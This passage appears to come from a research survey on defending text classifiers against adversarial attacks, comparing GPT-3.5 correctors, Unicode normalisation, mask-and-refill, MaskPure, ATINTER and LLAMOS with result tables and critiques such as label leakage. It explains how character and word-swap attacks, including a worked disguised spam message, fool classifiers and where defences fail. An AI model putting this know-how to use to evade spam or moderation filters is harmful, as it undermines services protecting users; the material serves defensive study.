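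The team took 256 short texts from each of three datasets: film reviews, messages that express emotions, and spam mixed with legitimate messages. It used three attacks. The first replaced characters at random and the second replaced words at random, each with a probability of 15%. In the third, a language model swapped in synonyms or similar-looking characters. Each attack could try up to 128 altered versions of a text to find one that the classifier got wrong. The last column below gives the recovery ratio, the share of the lost accuracy that the repair won back:

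(accuracy after repair − accuracy under attack) / (original accuracy − accuracy under attack).

| Attack | Texts | Original accuracy (%) | Under attack (%) | After repair (%) | Recovery ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Film reviews | 97.7 | 14.8 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| Random characters | Emotions | 77.3 | 13.7 | 71.9 | 91.4 |
| Random characters | Spam | 87.9 | 34.8 | 87.5 | 99.3 |
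| Random words | Film reviews | 97.7 | 18.4 | 50.4 | 40.4 |
| Random words | Emotions | 77.3 | 16.8 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| Random words | Spam | 87.9 | 62.1 | 79.7 | 68.2 |
| Language model | Film reviews | 97.7 | 19.9 | 93.4 | 94.5 |
| Language model | Emotions | 77.3 | 20.7 | 71.9 | 90.3 |
| Language model | Spam | 87.9 | 8.2 | 87.5 | 99.5 |

Peng and colleagues summarise these results as an average recovery of 81.6%, but the ratio averages about 95% for random character changes and for the language model's edits, and only about 55% for random word changes. After the first two kinds of change, the repaired spam texts came within one message out of 256 of the original accuracy. After random word changes, they fell about 21 messages short.

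Words replaced at random are hard to restore because the replacement gives no clue to the original spelling. If a program replaces "terrific" with "carpet", the corrector can tell that something is wrong with "The film was carpet" but not whether the reviewer liked the film. A human reader can't tell either, so some of these texts are not adversarial inputs in the strict sense, and the low scores are not entirely due to weaknesses in the corrector. Attacks that substitute a fitting synonym are a different problem because they keep the meaning and make the change hard to notice.

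The language model's edits harmed the spam classifier most, cutting its accuracy to 8.2%, but GPT-3.5 undid almost all of that harm. Peng and colleagues found that these edits were easier for people to read than random ones, because the model chose similar-shaped characters. The edits also left GPT-3.5 more to work from, so at the same level of disturbance, its repairs of these edits were substantially closer to the original text than its repairs of random character changes. An attacker who disguises characters faces a trade-off, since a heavier disguise is harder to repair but also harder for the intended victim to read.

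When the rate of random character replacement doubled from 15% to 30%, the recovery ratio for character damage fell to between 71% and 84%. A five-letter word has a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of staying intact at the lower rate but only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) at the higher one, so the heavier attack also damages more of the context that the corrector needs to restore each word.

All of these tests used fixed examples, so none of the attacks could adapt to GPT-3.5's repairs. Peng and colleagues also do not report accuracy on ordinary texts after GPT-3.5 has processed them, so their results do not show how often it over-corrects.

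The wording of the prompt had a sizeable effect. A bare instruction to restore the text gave a recovery ratio of 76.4% for film reviews. Also requiring output in a fixed machine-readable format raised the ratio to 88.5% and reduced the average distance from the original text from 0.21 to 0.09. One likely reason is that a strict format makes the model less likely to add comments, which the classifier would process as part of the review. Adding worked examples as well brought the texts slightly closer to the originals but lowered the recovery ratio to 86.1%, so closer copies were not always classified more accurately. On spam, one version of the prompt scored 100.75%, meaning the classifier did marginally better on the repaired texts than on the originals.

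The third stage uses SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among the words that produced it. Let N be the set of n words in the text, and let f(S) be the classifier's output when it receives only the words in S. The contribution of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out i. In effect, SHAP adds the word to every possible combination of the others and averages the change in the output. A 20-word message has 524,288 such combinations for each word, so practical versions take a sample, and Peng and colleagues put the cost at thousands of classifier calls. This is one reason why they keep a small classifier in the middle instead of letting GPT-3.5 label the text itself. In one of their examples, an attack turned "pretty" and "restless" into "pr@tty" and "restle$s". SHAP showed that the classifier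 had then based its verdict on "feeling" and "right", the readable words that remained.

### Two other correctors

*Evaluating Adversarial Defense in the Era of Large Language Models* (Studnia, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to correct typos. The model to be protected is also a large language model, and in one arrangement it corrects its own input before doing the task. The paper combines typo correction with two other defences, a prompt that warns the model about adversarial content and extra training on corrupted inputs. It reports that these defences raised robustness by up to 20%. Because this maximum covers all three, it gives little idea of what typo correction achieves alone.

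Olatunji and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to correct text before it reached their paper-sorting systems. In the prompt, they described the two tricks to look for, lookalike characters and reordered ones, and told the model to return the text unchanged if it found neither. They also included three worked examples. One begins with a title printed as "The mgprir huristic fr discvring prtin squnc pttrns", with the replaced letters missing, and corrects it to "The megaprior heuristic for discovering protein sequence patterns". Another corrects "clopsuspension" to "colposuspension", a surgical procedure. That correction requires knowledge of specialist vocabulary as well as spelling.

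These examples show what the corrector should do, but Olatunji and colleagues did not separately measure how well it works. They measured the damage from altered characters without the corrector, then tested the full defence, which also removes suspicious citation links, against an attack that changes only links. The improvement they report therefore does not show how much of the accuracy lost to lookalikes and reordering GPT-4 Turbo would recover.

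They considered a repair for these tricks that needs less computation, rendering the text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition software. This should discard everything a human cannot see. They decided against it because earlier research had found that such software misreads lookalike characters more often than ordinary ones.

### When a cheaper repair is enough

Many disguises can be removed without a language model. Unicode normalisation is a standard procedure that converts variant forms of a character into a common one. One form of it, NFKC, turns full-width letters, circled numbers and joined letters such as "ﬁ" into their plain equivalents. It is fast, it gives the same result every time, and instructions in the text cannot change what it does.

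Normalisation misses some disguises. NFKC does not change the Cyrillic "а", because it is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one. To convert it, a service has to add a table of lookalikes, such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes. Converting every Cyrillic "а" would corrupt Russian text, so a sensible rule might convert only words that mix the two alphabets. NFKC also leaves zero-width spaces in place. A filter can delete them, but other invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as shaping Persian words, joining the parts of an emoji, and controlling text direction in Arabic and Hebrew.

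An ordinary spell-checker works well when a common word has one or two wrong letters and no other common word is equally close. It does badly with names, slang and technical terms, and it usually can't reliably choose between "from" and "form". The vocabulary lookup that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested in August 2026 restored about two thirds of randomly misspelt words but did not significantly improve accuracy.

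Small purpose-built correctors fall between these tools and a large language model. Bitton, Evtimov and Pavlova report in *Adversarial Text Normalization* that their normaliser restored baseline performance on attacked text with little computation. They tested it on hate speech detection and entailment, and present it as a defence against character-level attacks across tasks. They consider adversarial retraining more suitable for changes of meaning. *Learning from Mistakes* (2024) describes a trained corrector for Chinese, where writers disguise a character by substituting one that looks or sounds similar. The corrector also works as an add-on defence for Chinese and English classifiers, and its developers report that it extends to new models and datasets without further training.

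A general-purpose language model helps most when the right repair depends on the meaning of the sentence, when the vocabulary is specialised, or when the attacker has mixed several tricks that no single rule covers. For an invisible space, one line of normalisation code is more reliable and takes much less computation. The two approaches also work well together, since normalisation can fix the unambiguous cases first and leave the language model with cleaner text.

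### One spam message from start to finish

Suppose a spammer sends this invented message:

"You have w#n a free pr1ze. C1ick here to c1aim £100 by 10 May."

It also contains two changes that a reader cannot see. Both e's in "free" are Cyrillic, and a zero-width space splits "here". A spam classifier that relies on words such as "won", "free", "prize" and "claim" may detect none of them.

In the first step, character clean-up, the filter deletes the zero-width space and replaces the Cyrillic letters with Latin ones, because the rest of the word is in the Latin alphabet. The message looks the same on the screen, but the classifier can now recognise "free" and "here".

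The digits are more awkward. A rule that replaces every "0" with "o" and every "1" with "l" produces

"You have w#n a free prlze. Click here to claim £loo by lo May."

Replacing every "1" with "l" repairs "c1ick" and "c1aim" but spoils "pr1ze", as well as amounts and dates that contain a 1. Replacing it with "i" fixes "pr1ze" but breaks the other two words. A better rule is to leave separate numbers unchanged, try both letters inside words and keep whichever result is in the dictionary. This recovers all three words without a language model.

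The dictionary cannot settle "w#n", since "wan", "win" and "won" all fit. The context settles it, because "You have" calls for "won". A language model can make this choice and correct the digits in the same pass, giving

"You have won a free prize. Click here to claim £100 by 10 May."

The classifier receives this version and has a good chance of labelling it spam. If a moderator asks why, SHAP can show how much "free", "prize" and the other words contributed.

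Restoring a disguised message removes evidence that it is spam. Legitimate companies rarely write "pr1ze" or hide a space inside "here", so the disguise is itself good evidence, but Genshin's classifier receives only the restored text. A service could keep the evidence by counting the characters changed during the repair and using that count alongside the classifier's output. It would have to treat the count with some caution, because people who type badly or write in a second language also send texts that need many corrections.

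## Rewriters trained to undo attacks

When an attack replaces whole words, the original spelling is gone, so a corrector has to rely on the rest of the sentence or on knowledge of what attack programs usually do. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built correctors of both kinds, using language models that are small by 2026 standards. Mask-and-refill erases words at random and has a language model fill the gaps. ATINTER, a rewriter from 2023, was trained on thousands of attacks to reverse them. It raised the share of TextFooler's attacks that a BERT news classifier withstood from 18% to 73%, but only from 5% to 24% for short sentences from film reviews.

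### Mask and refill

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) adapts a method from image classification, where defenders add random noise to a picture and use a generative model to remove it, hoping this also removes the attacker's changes. Text has no equivalent of faint noise, so the method hides words instead. BERT can fill the gaps because its original training included guessing hidden words.

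1. The system makes N copies of the input. The standard setting is N = 10.
2. In each copy, it replaces randomly chosen words with a mask symbol and inserts extra masks at random places.
3. A masked language model fills every mask with a word that fits the context, which produces the texts x̂₁, …, x̂_N.
4. The classifier scores each of these texts, and the system averages its confidence in each label y:

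S_y(x) = (1/N) Σ F_y(x̂ᵢ)

The label with the highest average wins.

Masking random words and refilling them with a language model works against word swaps because the model will rarely choose the attacker's word again. TextFooler replaces "contrived" with "engineered" because of the effect on the classifier, while the language model picks whatever suits the sentence from a vocabulary of thousands of words. If a share m of the words is masked in each copy of the text, all d swapped words survive in a copy with probability (1 − m)^d. With three swaps and m = 0.3, that is 34%, so about two thirds of the copies lose at least one swap. Losing one swap is often enough to restore the correct label. If it were always enough, and the refilling did no harm elsewhere, a majority vote of 11 copies would be right about 86% of the time.

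Refilling the masks does some harm because some of them hide words that matter. If a mask hides the last word of "The film was terrific", the language model may well fill in "terrible". Most copies keep any given word, so averaging limits the damage, and Li and colleagues found that the method depends heavily on averaging. The table shows percent accuracy on 100 IMDB reviews. In these tests, TextFooler could choose from 12 candidates per word instead of its usual 50. BERT-Attack, like BAE, takes its replacement words from BERT.

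| Version | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| One copy | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| Several copies | 94 | 72 | 60 |
| Several copies, one model trained to classify and refill | 95 | 76 | 67 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 93 | 86 | 77 |

A single copy probably does so badly because the attacker gets many tries. Suppose a random refill flips a review's label only 5% of the time. An attacker who sends 100 variants of the review then has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one wrong label, even if none of the swaps has an effect. The attack program counts that as a success, although the same text might get the right label if it were sent again.

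The last two rows of the table and the main results come from systems that retrain the classifier. On a larger test set, the full system raised robust accuracy against TextFooler on IMDB reviews from 20.4% to 81.5% when the attack had 12 candidates per word, and from 2.8% to 51.0% when it had 50. On AG News, robust accuracy rose from 32.8% to 61.5% with 12 candidates and from 19.4% to 34.9% with 50. Clean accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point on each dataset.

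Li and colleagues argue that long candidate lists let the attacker damage the meaning of a text, so some of the remaining failures are not fair attacks. In an example that supports this, a few swaps such as "spins" for "revolves" cut the undefended classifier's confidence that a review was positive from 93% to 38%. Against the defended system, TextFooler kept swapping words until the review contained phrases like "oils can not last endless", and the confidence was still 80%. Many of the attacker's words also survived in the refilled copies, so the system had only broken up the combination of words that the attack depended on, without recovering the original review.

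### What MaskPure changed

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) uses the same procedure but leaves the classifier unchanged. A separate BERT model fills in the masked words. It was trained on ordinary text from the same dataset so that its guesses would resemble the texts the classifier was trained on. The system masks 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input and needs no examples of attacks.

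They also compared three ways of combining the copies. Suppose five copies give a label confidences of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16. Averaging gives 0.726. Counting votes gives 0.8, since four of the five copies favour the label. A winner-takes-all rule gives 1 to the label with the most votes and 0 to the rest. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, on 1,000 AG News items.

| Score the system reports | TextFooler, 12 candidates | TextFooler, 50 candidates | DeepWordBug |
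|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Average confidence | 63.9 | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| Share of votes | 76.3 | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Winner takes all | 85.8 | 84.0 | 87.8 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 96.3% throughout, compared with 95.9% for the classifier alone.

Part of the bottom row's lead has nothing to do with repairing text. Given the same copies, counting votes and winner-takes-all always produce the same label and differ only in the score that the attacker sees. If that score stays at 1 whichever word TextFooler deletes, the program can't identify which words matter or which synonym brings it closer to success. The rise from 69.3% to 84.0% therefore reflects an attack that lacks useful scores, and an attacker who works from labels alone would be hindered much less. Gietz and Kalita themselves call for attacks that can cope with voting.

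The average-confidence row is a better guide to how well the refilling works. In that row, robust accuracy still more than triples against the stronger version of TextFooler, with no change to the classifier. The same effect may explain why Li and colleagues gained nothing from making more copies. They suspect that averaging over more copies smooths the score, which helps the attacker detect small differences between candidate words.

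Gietz and Kalita think separate models do better because a single model trained for two jobs has to compromise between them. The evidence is mixed. With averaged scores, MaskPure beat the earlier system on AG News (53.5% against 34.9% with 50 candidates) but did worse on IMDB (73.0% against 81.5% with 12 candidates), where Gietz and Kalita tested only 100 reviews.

Random masking also permits a proof that sufficiently small attacks must fail. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the classifier returns class c after one random mask-and-refill of x. The text has j words, each copy leaves k of them visible, and the attacker replaces at most d words to produce x′. Then

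p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βΔ, where Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k)

and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Δ is the probability that at least one replaced word stays visible. When the masks cover all the replaced words, x and x′ become the same text and get the same label, so only the other cases can do harm. β is the probability that the classifier returns c for the original text in those other cases. If p_c(x) − βΔ is greater than one half, class c keeps its majority whichever d words the attacker replaces.

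The guarantee is weak. Gietz and Kalita report that, for the median AG News item, it covers one replaced word when the masks hide up to half of the text and two when they hide 60% or 70%. Even these figures look too high. For a single replaced word, Δ equals the visible share of the text, which is 0.7 at the standard setting. Gietz and Kalita approximate β by p_c(x), so p_c(x) − βΔ can't exceed 0.3 at that setting. By that formula, the masks must hide more than half of the text to cover even one word. TextFooler changed about one word in six in Jin and colleagues' film reviews, far more than any of these guarantees cover.

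### ATINTER: learning from each step of an attack

Random masking mostly hides words that the attacker hasn't changed. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a model to find and reverse the attacker's changes. Their model, ATINTER (Adversarial Text Interceptor and Rewriter), is a version of T5, a 2020 language model that takes in one text and produces another. The main version of ATINTER has 220 million parameters.

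The training data come from running TextFooler on every text in a classifier's training set. An attack that makes k changes produces a chain of texts, x → x₁ → x₂ → … → x_k, and each step lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label:

F_y(x) > F_y(x₁) > … > F_y(x_k)

Only x_k fools the classifier. But every earlier step has already done some damage, so Gupta and colleagues train the rewriter g to undo all of them:

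g(xᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k.

They add a second condition for ordinary text, which the rewriter should return unchanged:

g(x) = x.

For example, TextFooler turns "The child is at the beach" into "The youngster is at the shore". If it changes "child" first, the attack supplies three training inputs: "The youngster is at the beach", "The youngster is at the shore" and the original sentence. The desired output for all three is the original sentence. The rewriter never needs the true label, but the BERT classifier still influences the data because TextFooler chose its word swaps to fool that classifier.

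Besides AG News, the tests used SST-2 and MR, which contain sentences from film reviews, and MNLI, a three-way entailment task on pairs of sentences. The attack programs queried the whole system, including the rewriter. The table gives results for a BERT classifier with and without ATINTER. The attack columns show what Gupta and colleagues call "adversarial accuracy", the percentage of inputs classified correctly before the attack that are still classified correctly after it.

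| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 → 92.0 | 4.8 → 24.0 | 31.3 → 40.5 | 33.9 → 34.2 | 13.4 → 22.9 | 18.6 → 25.3 |
| MR | 84.2 → 84.3 | 10.7 → 21.1 | 37.3 → 45.7 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 18.7 → 26.4 | 22.3 → 32.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 → 83.0 | 1.1 → 16.1 | 4.2 → 9.7 | 19.3 → 20.4 | 2.4 → 10.9 | 4.2 → 9.5 |
| AG News | 94.9 → 94.7 | 18.2 → 73.0 | 47.7 → 63.9 | 84.8 → 87.3 | 43.2 → 63.9 | 38.9 → 49.7 |

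Averaged over the five attacks, the gain is about 21 points for AG News and between 7 and 9 points for the other datasets. Clean accuracy barely falls, but the rewriter slows the system down to 95 milliseconds per text. ATINTER also did better than ADFAR, the gated defence that retrains the classifier, in 18 of 20 comparisons. Outside AG News, however, most attacks still succeed. On SST-2, TextFooler fools the protected classifier on 76% of the sentences that the classifier would otherwise label correctly, though it needs 137 queries per sentence instead of 95.

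### Why the gains differ so much

ATINTER was trained only on TextFooler attacks and, as expected, gained most against TextFooler on all four datasets. Some of the training carries over to PWWS, which also swaps in synonyms from a list, and even to DeepWordBug, which misspells words. T5 had presumably already learned enough about English spelling to fix a few of the misspellings.

BAE is the exception, with gains of 0.2 to 2.5 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because BAE gets its replacement words from BERT instead of from a table of word vectors. BERT's words fit the sentence better, which leaves the rewriter fewer clues to work from. In their example, BAE turns "The government made a quick decision" into "The doctor made a quick decision". Nothing in the second sentence shows that a word was replaced, and a rewriter that changed every such sentence would ruin a lot of ordinary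 text. The swap also changes the meaning, so no corrector should be expected to undo it.

The differences between tasks depend more on how much evidence each text contains. A news item about football may mention a team, a score, a league and a coach, and the classifier can recognise the topic even if the rewriter restores only some of these. SST-2 sentences average nine words, and the sentiment often depends on one or two of them. Length can't fully explain the differences, because MNLI pairs average 34 words, close to the 44 in a news item, but gain much less from rewriting. In an entailment task one word can decide the answer, as with "kid" and "girl", so a rewrite that is nearly right may still get the wrong label.

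The amount of training data matters too. A rewriter trained on SST-2, which has 68,000 sentences, raised accuracy on MR under TextFooler attacks from 10.7% to 29.3%. A rewriter trained on MR itself, which has only about 11,000 sentences, raised it to 21.1%.

### Other classifiers, other tasks and larger rewriters

A corrector that leaves the classifier unchanged should in principle work with any classifier. Gupta and colleagues tested this by putting the rewriter trained on attacks against BERT in front of three related models, again on SST-2. Against TextFooler, adversarial accuracy rose from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point for each model. The gains in adversarial accuracy are close to BERT's, probably because TextFooler makes similar swaps against all four models.

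Moving the rewriter to a new task worked less well. The SST-2 rewriter, trained only on film reviews, raised adversarial accuracy on AG News from 18.2% to 30.8%, while the rewriter trained on news reached 73.0%. On MNLI, the SST-2 rewriter raised accuracy from 1.1% to 2.8%. An organisation with several classifiers for the same kind of text could therefore share one rewriter among them, but it would probably want to train another for each new kind of text.

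Training a rewriter to undo random word swaps helps only a little. Gupta and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, replaced 15% of the words at random with similar ones, and trained a rewriter to restore the originals. On SST-2, this training alone raised adversarial accuracy against TextFooler from 4.8% to 9.6%. When it came before the normal training, it raised accuracy from 24.0% to 26.5%. The rewriter evidently learns much less from random swaps than from those an attacker would choose.

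Size made a much larger difference. The next table shows adversarial accuracy on SST-2 for four sizes of T5 with the same training.

| Parameters | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | PWWS | DeepWordBug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 4.8 | 31.3 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| 60 million | 11.3 | 31.4 | 33.6 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 21.9 |
| 220 million | 24.0 | 40.5 | 34.2 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
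| 770 million | 31.1 | 51.0 | 36.9 | 30.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |
| 3 billion | 39.3 | 57.5 | 42.7 | 35.1 | 54.8 | 45.9 |

The smallest rewriter is nearly useless. After that, each step up multiplies the number of parameters by about 3.5 to 4 and adds about eight points to the average, with no sign of levelling off at 3 billion. Clean accuracy stays between 92.0% and 92.4% at every size. The steepest improvement is against DeepWordBug, whose misspellings are not in the attack training, so it must come mainly from what the larger models learned about English before that training. Larger models also do somewhat better against BAE, so at least some of its edits can be undone.

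The far larger models of 2026 may do better still, but the trend comes from one dataset, one classifier and one family of models. TextFooler still succeeded on about 60% of the sentences against even the largest of these rewriters, which had about 27 times as many parameters as the classifier it protected.

### How rewriters compare with other defences

Anyone who can retrain the classifier now has options that need less compute. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark covers eight ways of training a more robust classifier. It includes no rewriters, but it tests BERT on SST-2 against two of the same attacks, which allows a rough comparison. The table converts Gupta and colleagues' figures to robust accuracy by multiplying them by clean accuracy.

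| System | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone (Wang and Lin) | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial training (TAVAT) | 92.6 | 10.7 | 34.3 |
| Temperature scaling (TTSO++) | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 |
| BERT alone (Gupta and colleagues) | 92.4 | 4.4 | 28.9 |
| ATINTER, 220 million parameters | 92.0 | 22.0 | 37.3 |
| ATINTER, 3 billion parameters | 92.1 | 36.2 | 53.0 |

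TAVAT was the best of three adversarial training methods here. These methods multiplied the training time of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, by between 2 and 10, and ATINTER outperforms all three of them. TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own method, comes out ahead of even the 3-billion-parameter rewriter against TextFooler and level with it against TextBugger, while adding only about 10% to training time and no second model. During training it divides the classifier's raw scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities p:

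T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H(p) is the entropy, which is high when the classifier is unsure. Dividing by T makes the probabilities less extreme, and Wang and Lin attribute the gains to the resulting drop in overconfidence. An earlier version with a fixed temperature of 10 reached 41.6% against TextFooler, so most of the benefit comes from the high temperature rather than the adjustment.

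The comparison is imperfect because the two teams trained their classifiers separately and tested them on different SST-2 sentences, although the undefended classifiers started from similar levels. Neither team combined a rewriter with temperature scaling. The combination might be worth trying, since adversarial training added ten points to the gain from mask-and-refill in Li and colleagues' ablation.

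An organisation that rents its classifier can't use TTSO++ and has to choose among methods that work on the text. MaskPure and ATINTER were both tested on AG News against two of the same attacks, and their undefended classifiers were almost equally vulnerable. Against TextFooler, ATINTER's robust accuracy is about 69%, compared with 53.5% for MaskPure with averaged scores. Against DeepWordBug, ATINTER's is about 47% and MaskPure's about 69%. One would expect this, because ATINTER learned to undo the edits of one attack program, while MaskPure's random masks remove a misspelling as readily as a synonym. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has some reason to prefer MaskPure, though it requires running the classifier 11 times on every input.

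*DiffuseDef* (2024) moves the repair inside the classifier. It works on the hidden states, the lists of numbers into which a model such as BERT converts a text before choosing a label. An attack shifts these numbers from what the original text would have produced. *DiffuseDef* adds random noise to them, uses an extra trained layer to remove the noise over several steps, and averages several results before the final classification. This is closer to image purification than mask-and-refill is, because hidden states, like pixels, can change by small amounts. *DiffuseDef* reports clearly better results than earlier defences, with no loss of accuracy on clean text. However, the method needs access to the inside of the classifier, builds on adversarial training, and takes more parameters and computation than defences that don't average over several results. It also doesn't produce a repaired text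 that a moderator could read or that could be sent to a rented classifier.

In their June 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed name *DiffuseDef* as the main defence that new diffusion-based attacks on text should have to beat, and recommend MaskPure as a second target. They found no study that used gradients through either system to design an attack, as researchers have done with image purifiers. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues expected the ATINTER rewriter itself to be hard to attack but did not test this.

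## Rewriting by prompting a general-purpose language model

ATINTER learned to undo attacks by training on thousands of them. A general-purpose language model can attempt the same task from written instructions alone, and since late 2023 several teams have tried this on texts with altered words and sentences. When researchers gave GPT-3.5 only the text and asked for a paraphrase, a BERT news classifier's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.4% to 52.7%. Accuracy reached 81.3% in another test, but the researchers had put the correct label in that prompt. Other systems leave the label out, and their results range from a large drop in successful attacks to a loss of accuracy.

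### A prompt that contains the answer

Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite IMDB reviews and AG News items that TextFooler had altered. In the prompt, they ask GPT-3.5 to act as a teacher marking a quiz, where the question is the altered text and the student's answer is the classifier's label. They explain that an attack has manipulated the sentence and caused a misclassification. Then they list the possible categories, give the wrong and correct labels, and ask for a new sentence with the same meaning that will get the correct label. The unchanged classifier then labels the rewrite.

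The table shows accuracy in percent for a BERT classifier.

| Texts | Rewriting | TextFooler, 12 candidates | TextFooler, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | None | 20.4 | 2.8 |
| IMDB | GPT-3.5 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| AG News | None | 32.8 | 19.4 |
| AG News | GPT-3.5 | 83.6 | 81.3 |

A RoBERTa classifier scored within three points of BERT in every test with rewriting. The figures without rewriting come from Li and colleagues' paper on mask-and-refill, which used a separately trained BERT, so the gains from rewriting are approximate. Moraffah and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 scored far higher than mask-and-refill, which scored 34.9% on AG News with 50 candidates. But GPT-3.5 was tested only on fixed examples, an easier test than the whole-pipeline attack used against mask-and-refill.

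Label leakage means giving a corrector information about the true label that it would not have in use. Here the leakage is complete because the prompt contains the correct label, and a service that knew the label would not need a classifier. A program that copied the label from the prompt would score 100%. GPT-3.5 and BERT together scored 73.5% on the harder IMDB test, so this figure mainly measures how often GPT-3.5 can write a text that BERT assigns to the category given in the prompt.

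Language models are good at rewriting a text to change a classifier's label, even when the original text doesn't belong in the new category. Researchers often explain a classifier's decisions with counterfactuals, which are lightly edited texts that get a different label. *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write them. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024), two methods that used a language model and had no access to the classifier's gradients changed its label on 85% and 88% of SST-2 sentences. *iFlip* (2026) adds a feedback loop in which the language model is given the classifier's confidence or the words that most influenced its decision, and uses this to revise the text.

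The datasets differ, but these rates suggest that GPT-3.5 could have reached about 81% on AG News by writing text that fit the label it was given, even if it undid none of TextFooler's edits.

### What the other two prompts show

Moraffah and colleagues argue that their method does not depend on knowing the correct label, because it still reached 78% on AG News when they removed part of the prompt. They describe the removed part in two ways. They say it was the instruction to write text that would correct the misclassified label, but they also conclude that the method works "even when the original correct label of the sample is unknown", which implies that they removed the line stating the correct label as well.

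If the reduced prompt omitted only the instruction, it still contained the correct label. If it also omitted the line with that label, it presumably still included the classifier's label and the information that this label was wrong. For IMDB, which has two categories, that reveals the answer. AG News has four, so three remain, but the attack has usually pushed the text toward the most plausible wrong category, and ruling that one out helps a lot. For example, the story about the police and the email scam could plausibly be science or world news, so knowing that "world" is wrong leaves little to decide. Moraffah and colleagues tested the reduced prompt only on AG News.

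A real service could run the classifier first and pass its label to the corrector, but it could not reliably indicate when that label is wrong. The BERT classifier is right on about 94% of ordinary IMDB reviews, so a prompt stating that its label is wrong would be false equally often. A corrector that acted on that prompt would turn favourable reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa.

The paraphrase prompt, which contains no labels, list of categories or mention of an attack, reached 52.7% accuracy. By the recovery ratio used for Genshin, it recovered about 44% of the lost accuracy, compared with about 82% for the full prompt. The 44% is the better estimate of what GPT-3.5 could do here without help, though it may be too low because a request to paraphrase gives the model no indication that a strange word may be wrong. A fairer prompt would warn that somebody may have altered the text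 and leave out every label, but none of the three prompts does this.

The researchers also didn't report running GPT-3.5 on unaltered texts. The clean accuracies in their paper, such as 95.1% for AG News, are the classifier's own scores without rewriting, so they don't show how much ordinary text the method would damage.

Some of the published rewrites also recover the correct label without restoring the original wording. In one version of the police story, TextFooler had changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa". GPT-3.5 produced "Wiltshire Police issues warning about phishing email scam targeting their deception battalion massa." This keeps all three substituted words, but BERT labelled it science with 99.4% confidence. The rewrite moved "phishing", "email" and "scam" next to one another, which may have been enough to recover the label.

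A more serious error occurred in a news item about consumer prices. The original reported that prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. TextFooler replaced "reversed" with "quashed", and GPT-3.5 then wrote that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs". BERT correctly labelled the rewritten item as business with 99.9% confidence, but the item now misstates what happened to energy costs. Moraffah and colleagues present it as a success that keeps the original meaning.

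### LLAMOS: leaving the label out

In their system, LLAMOS, Lin and colleagues describe the classification task to a language model. They instruct it to leave natural sentences alone and to change manipulated ones so that they keep their meaning and get the correct label. The prompt doesn't include that label, so the model has to work it out.

The prompt then gives six lines of guidance. The model should change as few characters as possible, correct clear spelling errors and remove redundant symbols. It may replace, delete, add or reorder words if necessary. It should improve the structure and make the sentence coherent. These instructions conflict when a sentence is genuine but clumsy, because the model cannot improve its structure and leave it unchanged.

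The main tests used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and an attack called PromptAttack, in which a language model writes the adversarial inputs. The ensemble version of the attack tries several kinds of edit on each sentence and keeps one that works. The few-shot version also shows the attacking model five examples of the edit it should make. The six datasets cover sentiment (SST-2), entailment (RTE and two versions of MNLI), whether two questions are duplicates (QQP), and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

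| Dataset | Ensemble, no defence | Ensemble, LLAMOS | Few-shot ensemble, no defence | Few-shot ensemble, LLAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.00 | 23.77 | 75.23 | 48.94 |
| RTE | 34.30 | 8.91 | 36.12 | 9.58 |
| QQP | 37.03 | 16.11 | 39.61 | 16.49 |
| QNLI | 40.39 | 11.69 | 49.00 | 14.33 |
| MNLI-mm | 43.51 | 5.65 | 44.10 | 7.73 |
| MNLI-m | 44.00 | 17.66 | 45.97 | 19.05 |

Lin and colleagues report that the average success rate of the ensemble attack fell from 42.25% to 13.22%. The six figures in the table average slightly higher, at 42.5% and 14.0%.

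A larger problem is that the columns with and without LLAMOS seem to measure different attacks. Lin and colleagues also list accuracy against each of PromptAttack's nine kinds of edit separately. For SST-2, the lowest of these accuracies with LLAMOS is 74.45%, and accuracy on the original sentences is 97.66%. The success rate of that single kind of edit is

1 − 74.45 / 97.66 = 23.77%,

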